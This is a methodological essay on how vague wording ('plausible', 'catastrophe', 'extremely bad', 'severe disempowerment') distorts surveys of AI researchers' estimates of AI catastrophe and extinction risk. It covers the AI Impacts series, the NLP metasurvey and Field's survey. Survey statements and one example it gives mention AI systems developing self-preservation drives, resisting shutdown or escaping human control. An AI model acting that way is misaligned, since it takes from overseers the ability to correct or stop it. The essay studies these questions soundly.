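Some organisations have responded by giving "likely" an official probability range. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60% to 90% for NATO. The NLP researchers had no official range for "plausible", and they probably agreed on its meaning no more closely than the avalanche forecasters did on "likely".

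Some respondents also objected to the phrase "decisions made by AI", commenting that AI systems don't make decisions because people choose the training data, the design, the tests and the uses. Someone who holds this view strictly could reject the statement and still expect a disaster. The phrase seems to exclude a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a virus, since the terrorist makes the decision. But "machine learning systems" is broad enough to include a simple program that misreads a radar signal.

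That program might be only one of many causes of a war, and the words "could cause" don't specify how large a part AI must play. In the comments, some respondents thought it ridiculous that AI would start a nuclear war, because nobody would ever hand it the "big red button". Others thought that an AI system with a minor role, as one indicator among several, could set off a catastrophe by making a mistake at a tense moment. One of the organisers also described a wide range of interpretations, including weapons launches that result from systems failing in situations unlike their training data.

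These respondents were all thinking about nuclear war itself, although the statement mentions it only as a measure of severity. A pandemic or a collapse of the food supply would also count if it did as much harm. Those who disagreed because of the red button rejected one way a catastrophe could happen and perhaps never considered others.

The comparison may also have had the opposite effect and raised agreement, just as adding a cause raised probability estimates in Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting experiments. A respondent who had never connected language models with missiles might have remembered stories of false alarms and agreed. Without a second version of the statement that omits nuclear war, there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

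Respondents who did treat nuclear war only as a measure of severity still had to decide how bad it would be. Estimates of deaths range from tens of millions, counting only the explosions and fires, to billions, including a famine after smoke from burning cities has dimmed the sun for years. So the severity threshold could be a hundred times higher for someone who had read about nuclear winter than for someone who had not. Michael and colleagues also worry that respondents' answers may be poorly calibrated because an all-out nuclear war is so far from what they normally think about.

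### Who agreed

On average, respondents predicted that 37% of their colleagues would agree, almost exactly the actual share. They could have been this accurate even if they understood the statement differently, because people can predict how colleagues will react to a sentence without knowing what those colleagues will imagine when they read it.

Twice as many respondents, 73%, agreed that automation could plausibly lead to social change at least on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Both statements cover "this century" and rely on a historical comparison. A respondent who reads "plausible" loosely in one will probably do so in the other, so differing interpretations of the word are unlikely to explain the gap. Respondents may have thought an economic revolution much more likely than a catastrophe, or they may have wanted better evidence before agreeing to something so grim.

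Women agreed with the catastrophe statement more often (46%), as did people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority in the field (53%). These figures imply agreement rates of roughly 33% among respondents who weren't women and 30% among those who didn't consider themselves part of such a minority. Michael and colleagues suggest that women and minority respondents are more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology, perhaps because existing technology has harmed them disproportionately.

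That may be right, but the groups may also have imagined different events, as different kinds of people did with "energy crisis". The survey did not ask what respondents had in mind. The groups were small, with 81 women and 85 members of under-represented minorities, and some people probably belonged to both.

A statistical analysis by Michael and colleagues gives a further hint about what respondents imagined. They looked for opinions that tend to go together. In one cluster, which they named "Deep Learning Pessimism", people who found a catastrophe plausible also tended to think that most NLP research is scientifically dubious, that research on explaining AI models is on the wrong track, and that the field's future impact will not be good.

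People who doubt that the field's methods work seem more likely to fear unreliable systems in important places than machines that outsmart everyone. If so, some of the 36% who agreed with the catastrophe statement were worried about poor engineering. This evidence is weak, though, because the cluster explains only 5.2% of the variation in answers, and respondents who thought advanced AI deserved more attention also agreed with the statement more often than others did.

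### Whether 36% understates concern

Some respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong, and said they would have agreed with a less extreme statement. Michael and colleagues infer that 36% underestimates the share of respondents who are seriously concerned about the negative impacts of AI.

The inference is sound as far as severity goes. Suppose the statement had described a catastrophe that kills at least a million people. Any disaster with as many deaths as an all-out nuclear war would pass that threshold, so everyone who agreed with the original statement because of the expected deaths should also agree with the milder one, provided they don't change their cutoff for "plausible". Some of the people who complained about the severity would agree too, so the agreement rate should rise above 36%.

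Some of the 36% who agreed may not be seriously concerned, so the result doesn't show that more than 36% are. A researcher might give a 30% probability to an AI disaster that kills a million people and 2% to one as bad as a nuclear war, and call an event plausible only if its probability is at least 5%. This researcher is very worried but disagrees with the statement. A colleague who gives both events a probability of 0.1%, and takes "plausible" to mean "not absurd", agrees with it and may hardly ever think about the subject. The organisers allowed for respondents like the first researcher but not for those like the second.

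The survey offers some evidence that people like the second researcher exist. In it, 23% of respondents, well over half of those who found a catastrophe plausible, agreed with the catastrophe statement and also expected future NLP research to have a positive impact on the world. Michael and colleagues suggest that many of them did not take "plausible" to mean likely, or thought the benefits outweighed the risk. Some may also have expected the danger to come from a different branch of AI. Only the first explanation implies that the 36% includes people with little concern, and the survey cannot distinguish among the three.

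The comments don't reliably show which error is larger. Respondents who disagreed only because of the severity had a reason to complain, unlike those who agreed while thinking the probability was only 0.1%. The instructions also asked for comments specifically from people who called a question ill-posed or preferred not to answer, which probably brought in more objections.

Who should count as "seriously concerned" is also debatable. A 0.1% chance of a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war is far higher than most people would accept from, say, a new power station. Someone who gives that probability arguably ought to be concerned, but the survey had no question about whether they were.

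Michael and colleagues are cautious about treating the answers as beliefs. They suggest that respondents may have agreed with a statement because they associated it with a group they belonged to, or may have replaced a hard question with an easier one. For the catastrophe statement, the easier question might have been whether AI is worrying, in which case the answer would have had little to do with the event or its probability.

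A second version of the statement with a milder comparison would have tested the inference directly. The organisers considered writing several versions of each statement and showing each respondent one at random, but decided against it because it would have complicated the analysis.

The organisers also tested the survey on about 26 people first and changed the wording in response. According to one organiser, these people often pushed for statements that the field would find controversial. This suited a survey about controversies, but it makes the agreement rate harder to read as a measure of alarm. If the organisers had chosen a milder comparison, they might have found near-unanimous agreement and dropped the statement as too dull.

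### Terms left undefined on purpose

Michael and colleagues gave respondents a comparison for "catastrophe", but deliberately gave neither a comparison nor a definition for two other contested terms. These were "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and "understand", in statements about whether a language model could understand language. They told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the community should use.

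They argue that some respondents would have objected to any definition of either term, and that it is worth finding out how the field should use these words. They add that a definition of "understand" could have presupposed an answer to the question.

This is a good argument in the case of "understand". Two researchers can agree about everything a language model does and still disagree about whether it understands, because they have different ideas of what understanding is. Either of two definitions would have largely decided the result. If the organisers had defined understanding as giving correct answers to questions about a text, many sceptics would have had to agree. If they had defined it as having experience of the things words refer to, almost nobody could have agreed about a model trained only on text.

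The argument is much weaker for "catastrophe". If a survey defined a catastrophe as 100 million deaths, respondents would still have to judge how likely AI is to cause one. Some would object that the definition leaves out harms they care about, but they could still estimate that probability. And almost everyone who reads the 36% figure wants to know what NLP researchers expect to happen, not how they use the word "catastrophe".

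The case for leaving the term undefined is stronger when people disagree about how bad an outcome would be. Some would consider a permanent loss of political freedom as bad as a nuclear war, and a definition based on deaths would exclude it without justification. But researchers could ask about loss of freedom and deaths in separate questions and let readers decide which outcomes are catastrophes.

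Researchers also learn little about how respondents use an undefined term unless they ask what respondents meant. The metasurvey had a comment box at the end of each section but no question about definitions. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, but nobody can tell how much of the disagreement was about the models and how much was about the word "understand". Many respondents commented that they would have preferred a set definition of the word, yet only 3% to 5% called any of the statements about understanding ill-posed, and most of the others chose an answer.

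## From "extremely bad" to "extinction or severe disempowerment" in the AI Impacts surveys

The NLP survey's organisers decided against randomly giving respondents different versions of a statement, but AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, did this in its surveys of AI researchers. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It kept most of the questions the same but added new wordings for the worst outcomes, so the series is a useful test of how much wording matters.

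### An example in brackets

The oldest of these questions concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the full question. Respondents assume that such machines will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five descriptions of their overall long-run impact on humanity. The options are "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as its example, "on balance good", roughly neutral, "on balance bad", and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

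The example in brackets shows that extinction counts as "extremely bad", which few people would have doubted. It also gives a rough idea of the scale of harm but sets no lower limit. A researcher who expects a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a war that kills a billion people, still has to guess whether that belongs under "extremely bad" or "on balance bad". Some readers will take extinction as one example and include anything nearly as terrible, while others will treat it as the definition and include nothing else.

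The words "overall impact" and "in the long run" also matter. If AI caused a war that killed 100 million people but also ended poverty and most disease over the following centuries, a respondent could reasonably call this "on balance good". The same respondent could agree with the NLP survey's statement about a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war and still give "extremely bad" a probability of zero.

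The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that this means the median researcher gave such outcomes a 5% chance, not that 5% of researchers expect them. Answers varied widely. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least 10%, while 25% gave zero. A 2019 survey by another team used the same label but defined high-level machine intelligence differently, and its median was 2%.

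### The questions about extinction

Grace (2022), who leads the surveys, writes that the levels of badness in this question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect". She therefore added two questions in 2022 that mention extinction directly, and the 2023 survey had a third. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause and the time limit.

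The table combines results from the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues) and its 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). The dots stand for the shared phrase about extinction or disempowerment.

| Wording | Respondents, 2023 | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% | 2022 median and mean (respondents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
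| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 5%, 14% (559) |
| "future AI advances causing …" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 5%, 15.7% (149) |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing …" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 10%, 20.5% (162) |
| "future AI advances causing … within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | not asked |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. A newspaper could accurately report the answer to the general question in the second row as either 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean).

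### A narrower event with a higher probability

The loss-of-control question describes a narrower event than the general one, because if humans die out after failing to control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused human extinction. Its probability therefore cannot be higher, yet it had the higher median in 2022, 10% against 5%. AI Impacts suggested two explanations. One was noise, which was plausible with only about 150 people in each group. The other was the representativeness heuristic, the shortcut behind the Linda problem.

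The 2023 survey had far more respondents, and the medians were again 10% and 5%. The means were 19.4% and 16.2%. Given the group sizes and the spread of answers, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys, so noise is no longer a good explanation.

The difference in medians overstates the effect, though. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their answer. Here the share who gave at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%. The mean was about a fifth higher, whereas the forecasters in Istanbul gave the narrower event more than three times the probability of the wider one. Perhaps many AI researchers already think of a loss of control when they read the general question, so naming it raises their estimates only a little.

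AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of the three questions, so each group should contain much the same mix of optimists and pessimists. Any difference between the groups' answers must therefore come from the wording or from chance. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. Random assignment cannot show why the wording mattered.

Tversky and Kahneman would say this happens because a named cause makes the story easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question. It asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction, but a hurried reader could think it asks how likely extinction is if humans lose control. A respondent could reasonably give a much higher answer to that question.

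Others may have objected to the word "causing". Someone who believes that technology never causes anything by itself, and that the cause is people's failure to control it, might accept the narrower statement and reject the general one. Some respondents to the NLP survey objected to the phrase "decisions made by AI" on similar grounds. AI Impacts could test both possibilities by asking people to restate the question in their own words after answering it.

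Extinction within 100 years is a narrower event than extinction at any time, so the answers for it should be lower. They had a lower mean, and a smaller share of them were at least 10%, although the difference in means is small enough to be chance. This fits the result for the runner's mile times, except that here each respondent saw only one of the two events.

### A broader category with a lower probability

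Grace added the extinction questions to find out whether "extremely bad" had included many lesser disasters. The 2022 medians for the old and new questions were similar, and Grace concluded that respondents to the old question had not just been exaggerating merely disastrous outcomes. Grace and colleagues later argued more cautiously that the similar answers might suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or comparable disempowerment.

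The reasoning is that if "extremely bad" covered a lot of lesser disasters, respondents should have given it a clearly higher probability than extinction or disempowerment alone. They didn't, so lesser disasters can't account for much of it. This works only if the two kinds of question produce comparable numbers, and the 2023 results suggest that they don't. An outcome as bad as extinction is surely extremely bad, so the mean for "extremely bad" should have been at least as high as the mean for the general extinction question. It was 9%, compared with 16.2%.

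An AI system that falls short of high-level machine intelligence could wipe out humanity, and this would count in the extinction question but not in the "extremely bad" one. Respondents seem unlikely to have attributed nearly half of the risk to such systems. More probably, something about the questions moved the answers by several percentage points. An effect of that size could easily hide a large share of lesser disasters in the "extremely bad" answers.

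Random assignment doesn't help to identify the effect of the wording, because every respondent received the "extremely bad" question and nearly all of them also received one of the other three. The questions also differ in more than wording. For "extremely bad", respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, while for extinction they wrote a single number. Spelling out alternatives tends to lower the probability people assign to each, as it did for the physicians' diagnoses. Order may also have mattered, because the "extremely bad" question came early in the survey and the extinction questions came at the end, when some respondents had just spent several minutes thinking about the dangers of AI.

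The answers to the two questions also changed differently over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. If both questions measured almost the same thing, the means should have fallen together. Only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a small fall, but probably not one of five points. The 2023 survey invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, but that change should have affected both questions, and authors from the original two conferences answered similarly to everyone else.

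Grace may be right that few respondents had lesser disasters in mind, but the similar medians are weak evidence for this. A question that divided "extremely bad" into extinction, disempowerment and everything else would test it far better.

### What "similarly severe disempowerment" leaves open

The newer wording is clearer about the scale of harm, but it introduces a term that may be even harder to interpret. While extinction is fairly definite, "disempowerment of the human species" could describe people in cages, a few thousand survivors in a ruined world, or billions of comfortable people living under AI systems that make every important decision.

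The words "similarly permanent and severe" should limit which outcomes count, but it isn't obvious what is as severe as extinction. A strict reader might say that nothing is, since people who are alive can at least enjoy their lives, so the mention of disempowerment adds almost nothing. Someone who values human self-government above all might include a future in which billions of people live comfortably but don't govern themselves, and might think that future quite likely.

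A dictatorship is another ambiguous case. If a small group used AI to rule everyone else forever, most humans would have lost their power, but humans would still be in charge, so it is unclear whether the species would have been disempowered. It is also unclear whether a gradual, voluntary handover to AI systems would count, or who would have to regret it for it to count.

AI Impacts chose the broader phrase because it was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, says it is unclear how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction. Some evidence suggests the share is low, since some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. The FAQ also notes that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than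 "disempowerment" does.

Two researchers could therefore both answer 10% even if one gives extinction a 9% chance and disempowerment 1%, and the other gives the reverse. Their answers would look identical in the published results, although their probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of nine.

Most people who quote the results leave out "severe disempowerment". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, cites the 14.4% for the next 100 years as a mean "extinction risk". The omission is understandable, since Grace and colleagues themselves present these results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) instead refers to "catastrophic outcomes", which is broader than either wording.

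### The criticism and the reply

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, news outlets reported in headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from AI researchers, including several about the wording.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He argued that many of the questions are written from the point of view of people who expect AI to end in disaster. He particularly disliked having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and said that almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions.

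The assumption matters because a 5% probability that depends on a machine's existence is lower overall if the machine may never be built. But only the "extremely bad" question includes this assumption, and its mean was the lowest of the four, below those of the extinction questions. If the survey exaggerates the risk, the assumption is probably not the main reason.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invites speculation about extinction without specifying how or when extinction would happen, or what the AI would be able to do. This is a fair description of the general question, but adding those details might not lower the estimates. The answers went up when AI Impacts specified a mechanism, the loss of human control. A more detailed scenario could raise them further, even though each added detail makes the event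 less probable.

Grace replied in the article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. The FAQ gives a fuller defence. AI Impacts tested the questions on people who took the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. It also asks about the same topic in several ways to see whether answers depend on the wording, and the medians for extinction or something similar were always 5% or 10%. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction.

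Having people talk through survey questions aloud is a good way to find misunderstandings, but it doesn't remove them. The survey's automation questions are an example. In 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but for every occupation the year was 2116. The 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Judging from their question testing, Grace and colleagues write that some people may think of physical work only when the question is about occupations. Others may think that employers must have adopted the machines, although the question says otherwise. AI Impacts has sensibly kept both questions so that it can compare results across years, but this means the misunderstandings remain too.

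Asking the question in several wordings is a strength that few other surveys share, and it shows that the median doesn't depend on one phrase. However, all four wordings mention human extinction, so comparing them cannot show how that mention, which Dietterich objected to, affects the answers. A fairer test would give some respondents "extremely bad" with no example, or with a milder one such as a long worldwide depression. The two halves of the 2023 sample offer a partial test, because only one half considered everyday risks first. The data are public, so anyone can check whether that half gave lower answers.

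Critics have also suggested that people write 5% when they mean something tiny, as members of the public seem to have done in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment. The FAQ answers that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. This is convincing for people who have an estimate that small, but less so for someone who has never formed an estimate and wants a number that means "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

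AI researchers can appear much less worried about extinction when a survey asks what concerns them most rather than how likely extinction is. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of researchers said they were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 9% named misinformation. These results are compatible with those of AI Impacts, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

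AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. The FAQ described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but they were still unpublished in March 2026, according to Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction market whose creator extended its deadline to wait for them. Researchers comparing their findings with the series therefore still use the 2023 results.

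### The same question at a public lecture

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered AI Impacts' general question before and after the event. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from between 40% and 60% to between 60% and 80%. The median among AI researchers who were asked the same question in 2023 was 5%.

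People who attend a lecture with that title are not representative of other groups, and this could explain most of the gap. But Kestin and Soares also changed the question, adding a bracketed sentence that asked respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in before it is too late could give a low answer to the original question and a high one to this version. The new question measures how dangerous AI would be without outside intervention, while answers to the original also depend on how likely intervention is.

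They also replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges, from "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)" to "Above 95% (near certain)". The middle range, 40% to 60%, is described as "roughly a coin flip". Schwarz's television viewers took the middle of a scale to be the normal answer, and people with no settled opinion about extinction may well do the same. The ranges are coarse at the low end, where most AI researchers' answers fall. Someone who would have written 5% now has to choose "5–20%", which Kestin and Soares count as 12.5% when they calculate means.

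The ranges also exaggerate the effect of the lecture. Kestin and Soares report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range. But 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer, and the mean rose by only about 6 percentage points.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience, the added sentence, the ranges and two more years of AI progress could all have contributed to the difference from the 2023 survey. Nobody can separate these influences afterwards. If the organisers had given a random half of the audience the original wording, they could at least have measured the effect of their own changes.

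### The same question for language models

Kauk (November 2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general 2023 question with its wording unchanged. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 AI researchers.

The models' answers may be so similar because the models were trained on much the same text. Their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like 18% of the time, and some models' training data very likely included text about the AI Impacts results. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. They are therefore poor evidence about the risk itself.

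The study includes a follow-up question that the human surveys lack. Kauk asked each model to choose, from four options, the most likely primary cause if the outcome occurred. The models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and competition between companies or countries in 10%. They hardly ever chose accidents within organisations or malicious use. If AI researchers think along the same lines, the general question and the loss-of-control question describe almost the same event for them, which would help explain the modest gap between their answers to the two. But this is a guess about people based on models' answers, because the 2,778 researchers surveyed were not asked about the cause.

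The prompt also differed from the human survey by showing the models the four causes, with examples of each, before they gave any answer. According to support theory, a list like this can raise the probability assigned to an outcome. Kauk could have avoided this by asking for the cause in a separate message after the models had given their estimate.

The follow-up also addresses only half of what the question leaves open. If a model cites a loss of control as the cause, its answer could refer to human extinction or to people surviving without any say in their future, and Kauk did not ask which.

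## What AI researchers have in mind when "catastrophic risks" are left undefined

Every version of AI Impacts' question about the worst outcomes mentions human extinction, so respondents have at least one example of such an outcome. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (February 2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, asked about "catastrophic risks", but the statements in the paper neither define the term nor give an example. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks (the abstract has 78%), and 43% agreed that the risks are generally overstated. These figures total more than 100%, so some respondents apparently agreed with both statements.

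### Who answered

Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10% responded. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship, so they had probably read many of the same things.

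Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the survey, and some results seem to be based on very few people. The average ratings for safety researchers all match multiples of 1/7, and those for people in industry all match multiples of 1/14, which suggests groups of 7 and 14. The same reasoning suggests there were about 55 academics.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral. These are the average ratings for five of them:

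| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
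| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

On average, academics and people in industry leaned towards agreeing with both of the first two statements. Only the safety researchers clearly accepted one and rejected the other. For them, agreeing that the risks are overstated would have come close to admitting that their own field exaggerates.

Field defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", intending this as a concrete benchmark, but left "catastrophic risks" undefined, though it needed a benchmark at least as much. Field took the survey's statements from interviews in which AI researchers responded to arguments about existential risk, but the survey's respondents had not necessarily heard those arguments.

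### How one person can agree with both statements

If the same people rated both statements, at least 77% + 43% − 100% = 20% of them agreed with both. If the two answers were unrelated, about 33% would have agreed with both. The actual share is probably somewhat smaller, since people who think the risks are overstated should be less likely to want researchers to worry about them.

These respondents may have had different events in mind for the two statements. The statement about overstated risks includes the term "advanced AI", which suggests future machines that outsmart everyone. The other doesn't specify a source of risk, so a respondent could think of a faulty program in a hospital or a power grid.

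The two answers can also be consistent when a respondent has the same event in mind for both. Structural engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing, even though very few bridges do, and an AI researcher may likewise think that a 1% chance of catastrophe deserves professional attention. Whether the risk is "overstated" depends on what other people claim. Field reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Someone who puts it at 10% could call the risk overstated after reading Yampolskiy and understated after reading LeCun.

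In the notation of the agreement model, let *c*ᵢ be respondent *i*'s cutoff for concern, and let *q*ᵢ be the probability that this respondent believes other people usually claim. The respondent agrees with both statements if

*c*ᵢ < *p*ᵢ(*E*) < *q*ᵢ

For example, a person might have a cutoff of 1%, believe the probability of extinction is 5%, and think public warnings imply 50%. This person would agree with both statements without contradicting themselves, so the 20% overlap is weak evidence that people imagined different events.

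The statement about AGI provides better evidence. Among respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so by the same arithmetic at least 19% of respondents held both this view and the view that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most of them were presumably thinking of a catastrophe that doesn't require AGI, though a few may have meant only that the public needn't worry yet. Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are shown, which would inflate both overlaps.

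### Events in the free-text answers

Field printed ten of the answers to an optional question about "the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI". Four of them named the idea that AI will turn on humans. One of these four respondents thought "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" were a more pressing risk. Another attributed the risk to structural harms that accumulate slowly, as fake news erodes people's shared view of the world, automation increases inequality, and autonomous weapons lead to more military confrontation.

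A respondent who doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI worried about people using AI tools where they don't belong, such as letting a neural network control a vehicle directly. Other respondents thought sceptics had misconceptions. One complained that people rule out catastrophe as impossible, and another listed the belief that people can turn off AIs that behave badly.

The respondent who worried about structural harms could easily have agreed with both of the seemingly conflicting statements. That person might think researchers should be concerned about wars and the erosion of a shared reality, but that the risk of rogue machines is overstated. The paper doesn't match the written answers to the same people's ratings, so readers can't check this.

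Field also chose which answers to print, so they don't show how common each interpretation was. Because the question was about misconceptions, respondents often described what they thought other people imagined. Still, the answers show that "catastrophic risk" brought very different things to mind, much as "all-out nuclear war" did for the NLP researchers who commented on the red button.

Slow structural harm doesn't fit the usual idea of a catastrophe as an event. Inequality can worsen for fifty years without anyone being able to say which year the catastrophe happened. A threshold of a million deaths would cover the wars this respondent feared but not the inequality.

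### Unfamiliarity or different readings

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. The survey asked respondents how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

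People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans. Of those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of the rest.

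These figures are compatible with Field's explanation but only weakly support it. Safety researchers know the terms best and worry the most, so even a few of them could produce much of the correlation. The correlation among academics alone would be more informative. Worry may also lead people to read the safety literature.

Field's survey included an experiment testing whether a short reading would change respondents' answers. Respondents rated the statements, read one of four texts assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three texts were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not discuss AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. With about 20 people per text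 and less than five minutes of reading, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides better evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation. Respondents reported how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a median probability of 5%, the same as respondents as a whole. If unfamiliarity made people dismiss the risk, their median should have been lower. However, people who haven't thought about the topic may choose 5% because it feels like a safe guess, and knowing the literature isn't quite the same as having thought about the topic.

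Alternatively, the groups may interpret "catastrophic risks" differently. The table offers some support for this. The three groups' averages are close on whether advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, a fairly specific prediction, but safety researchers are almost two points away from everyone else on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. However, the statement about turning off AIs is just as specific, and safety researchers and academics differ on it by more than a point and a half, so at least some of the disagreement seems to be about AI itself.

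The two explanations also overlap. Someone who used to think of deepfakes when they read "catastrophic risks" may, after learning about instrumental convergence, think of an AI that resists shutdown. Teaching people the concepts and then measuring their concern would therefore not show which explanation is right.

An experiment with four groups could separate the two explanations. A random half of the respondents would get a proper lesson in the safety concepts. Within each half, some respondents would rate statements that define a catastrophe as, say, the death of at least a million people, and an equal number would rate the statements as Field wrote them. If people are sceptical because they don't know the arguments, the lesson should raise concern with or without the definition. If they are mostly interpreting the phrase differently, the lesson should make much less difference when the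 statements include the definition.

It would be easier to ask respondents, right after they rate the statements, what they had in mind. Researchers could then compare people who pictured the same event but differed in how well they knew the safety literature.

### An open question about the greatest worry

Surveys can also leave out the word "catastrophe" and let respondents name their own fears. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Responsible AI UK reported the survey's figure of 3% for existential risk, and the full paper, posted in March 2026, explains how the team arrived at it.

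O'Donovan and colleagues identified 165,226 researchers with recent AI papers on the preprint server arXiv and invited a random 99,516 of them in June and July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the final data include only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts has criticised this low rate and the exclusion of a fifth of the completed surveys. The team says it kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form.

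Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. Topic-modelling software did not help, so one researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories by hand. The team then revised the list to 51 and assigned up to three categories to each answer. Ananya Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in the article for Responsible AI UK that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper gives no measure of how often two coders would have agreed.

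The choice of categories matters a great deal for the 3%, because several others are closely related to existential risk:

| Category | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | High-stakes decisions by AI that may not share our interests |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." |
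| Safety | 1.6% | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" |

Since one answer could belong to several categories, the combined share is between 4% and 12%. This is well below the share for harmful uses when those categories are merged too, as nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. At the upper end, the combined share would exceed malicious use alone, the largest single category at 10.6%, but it would be unfair to merge one set of categories and not the other.

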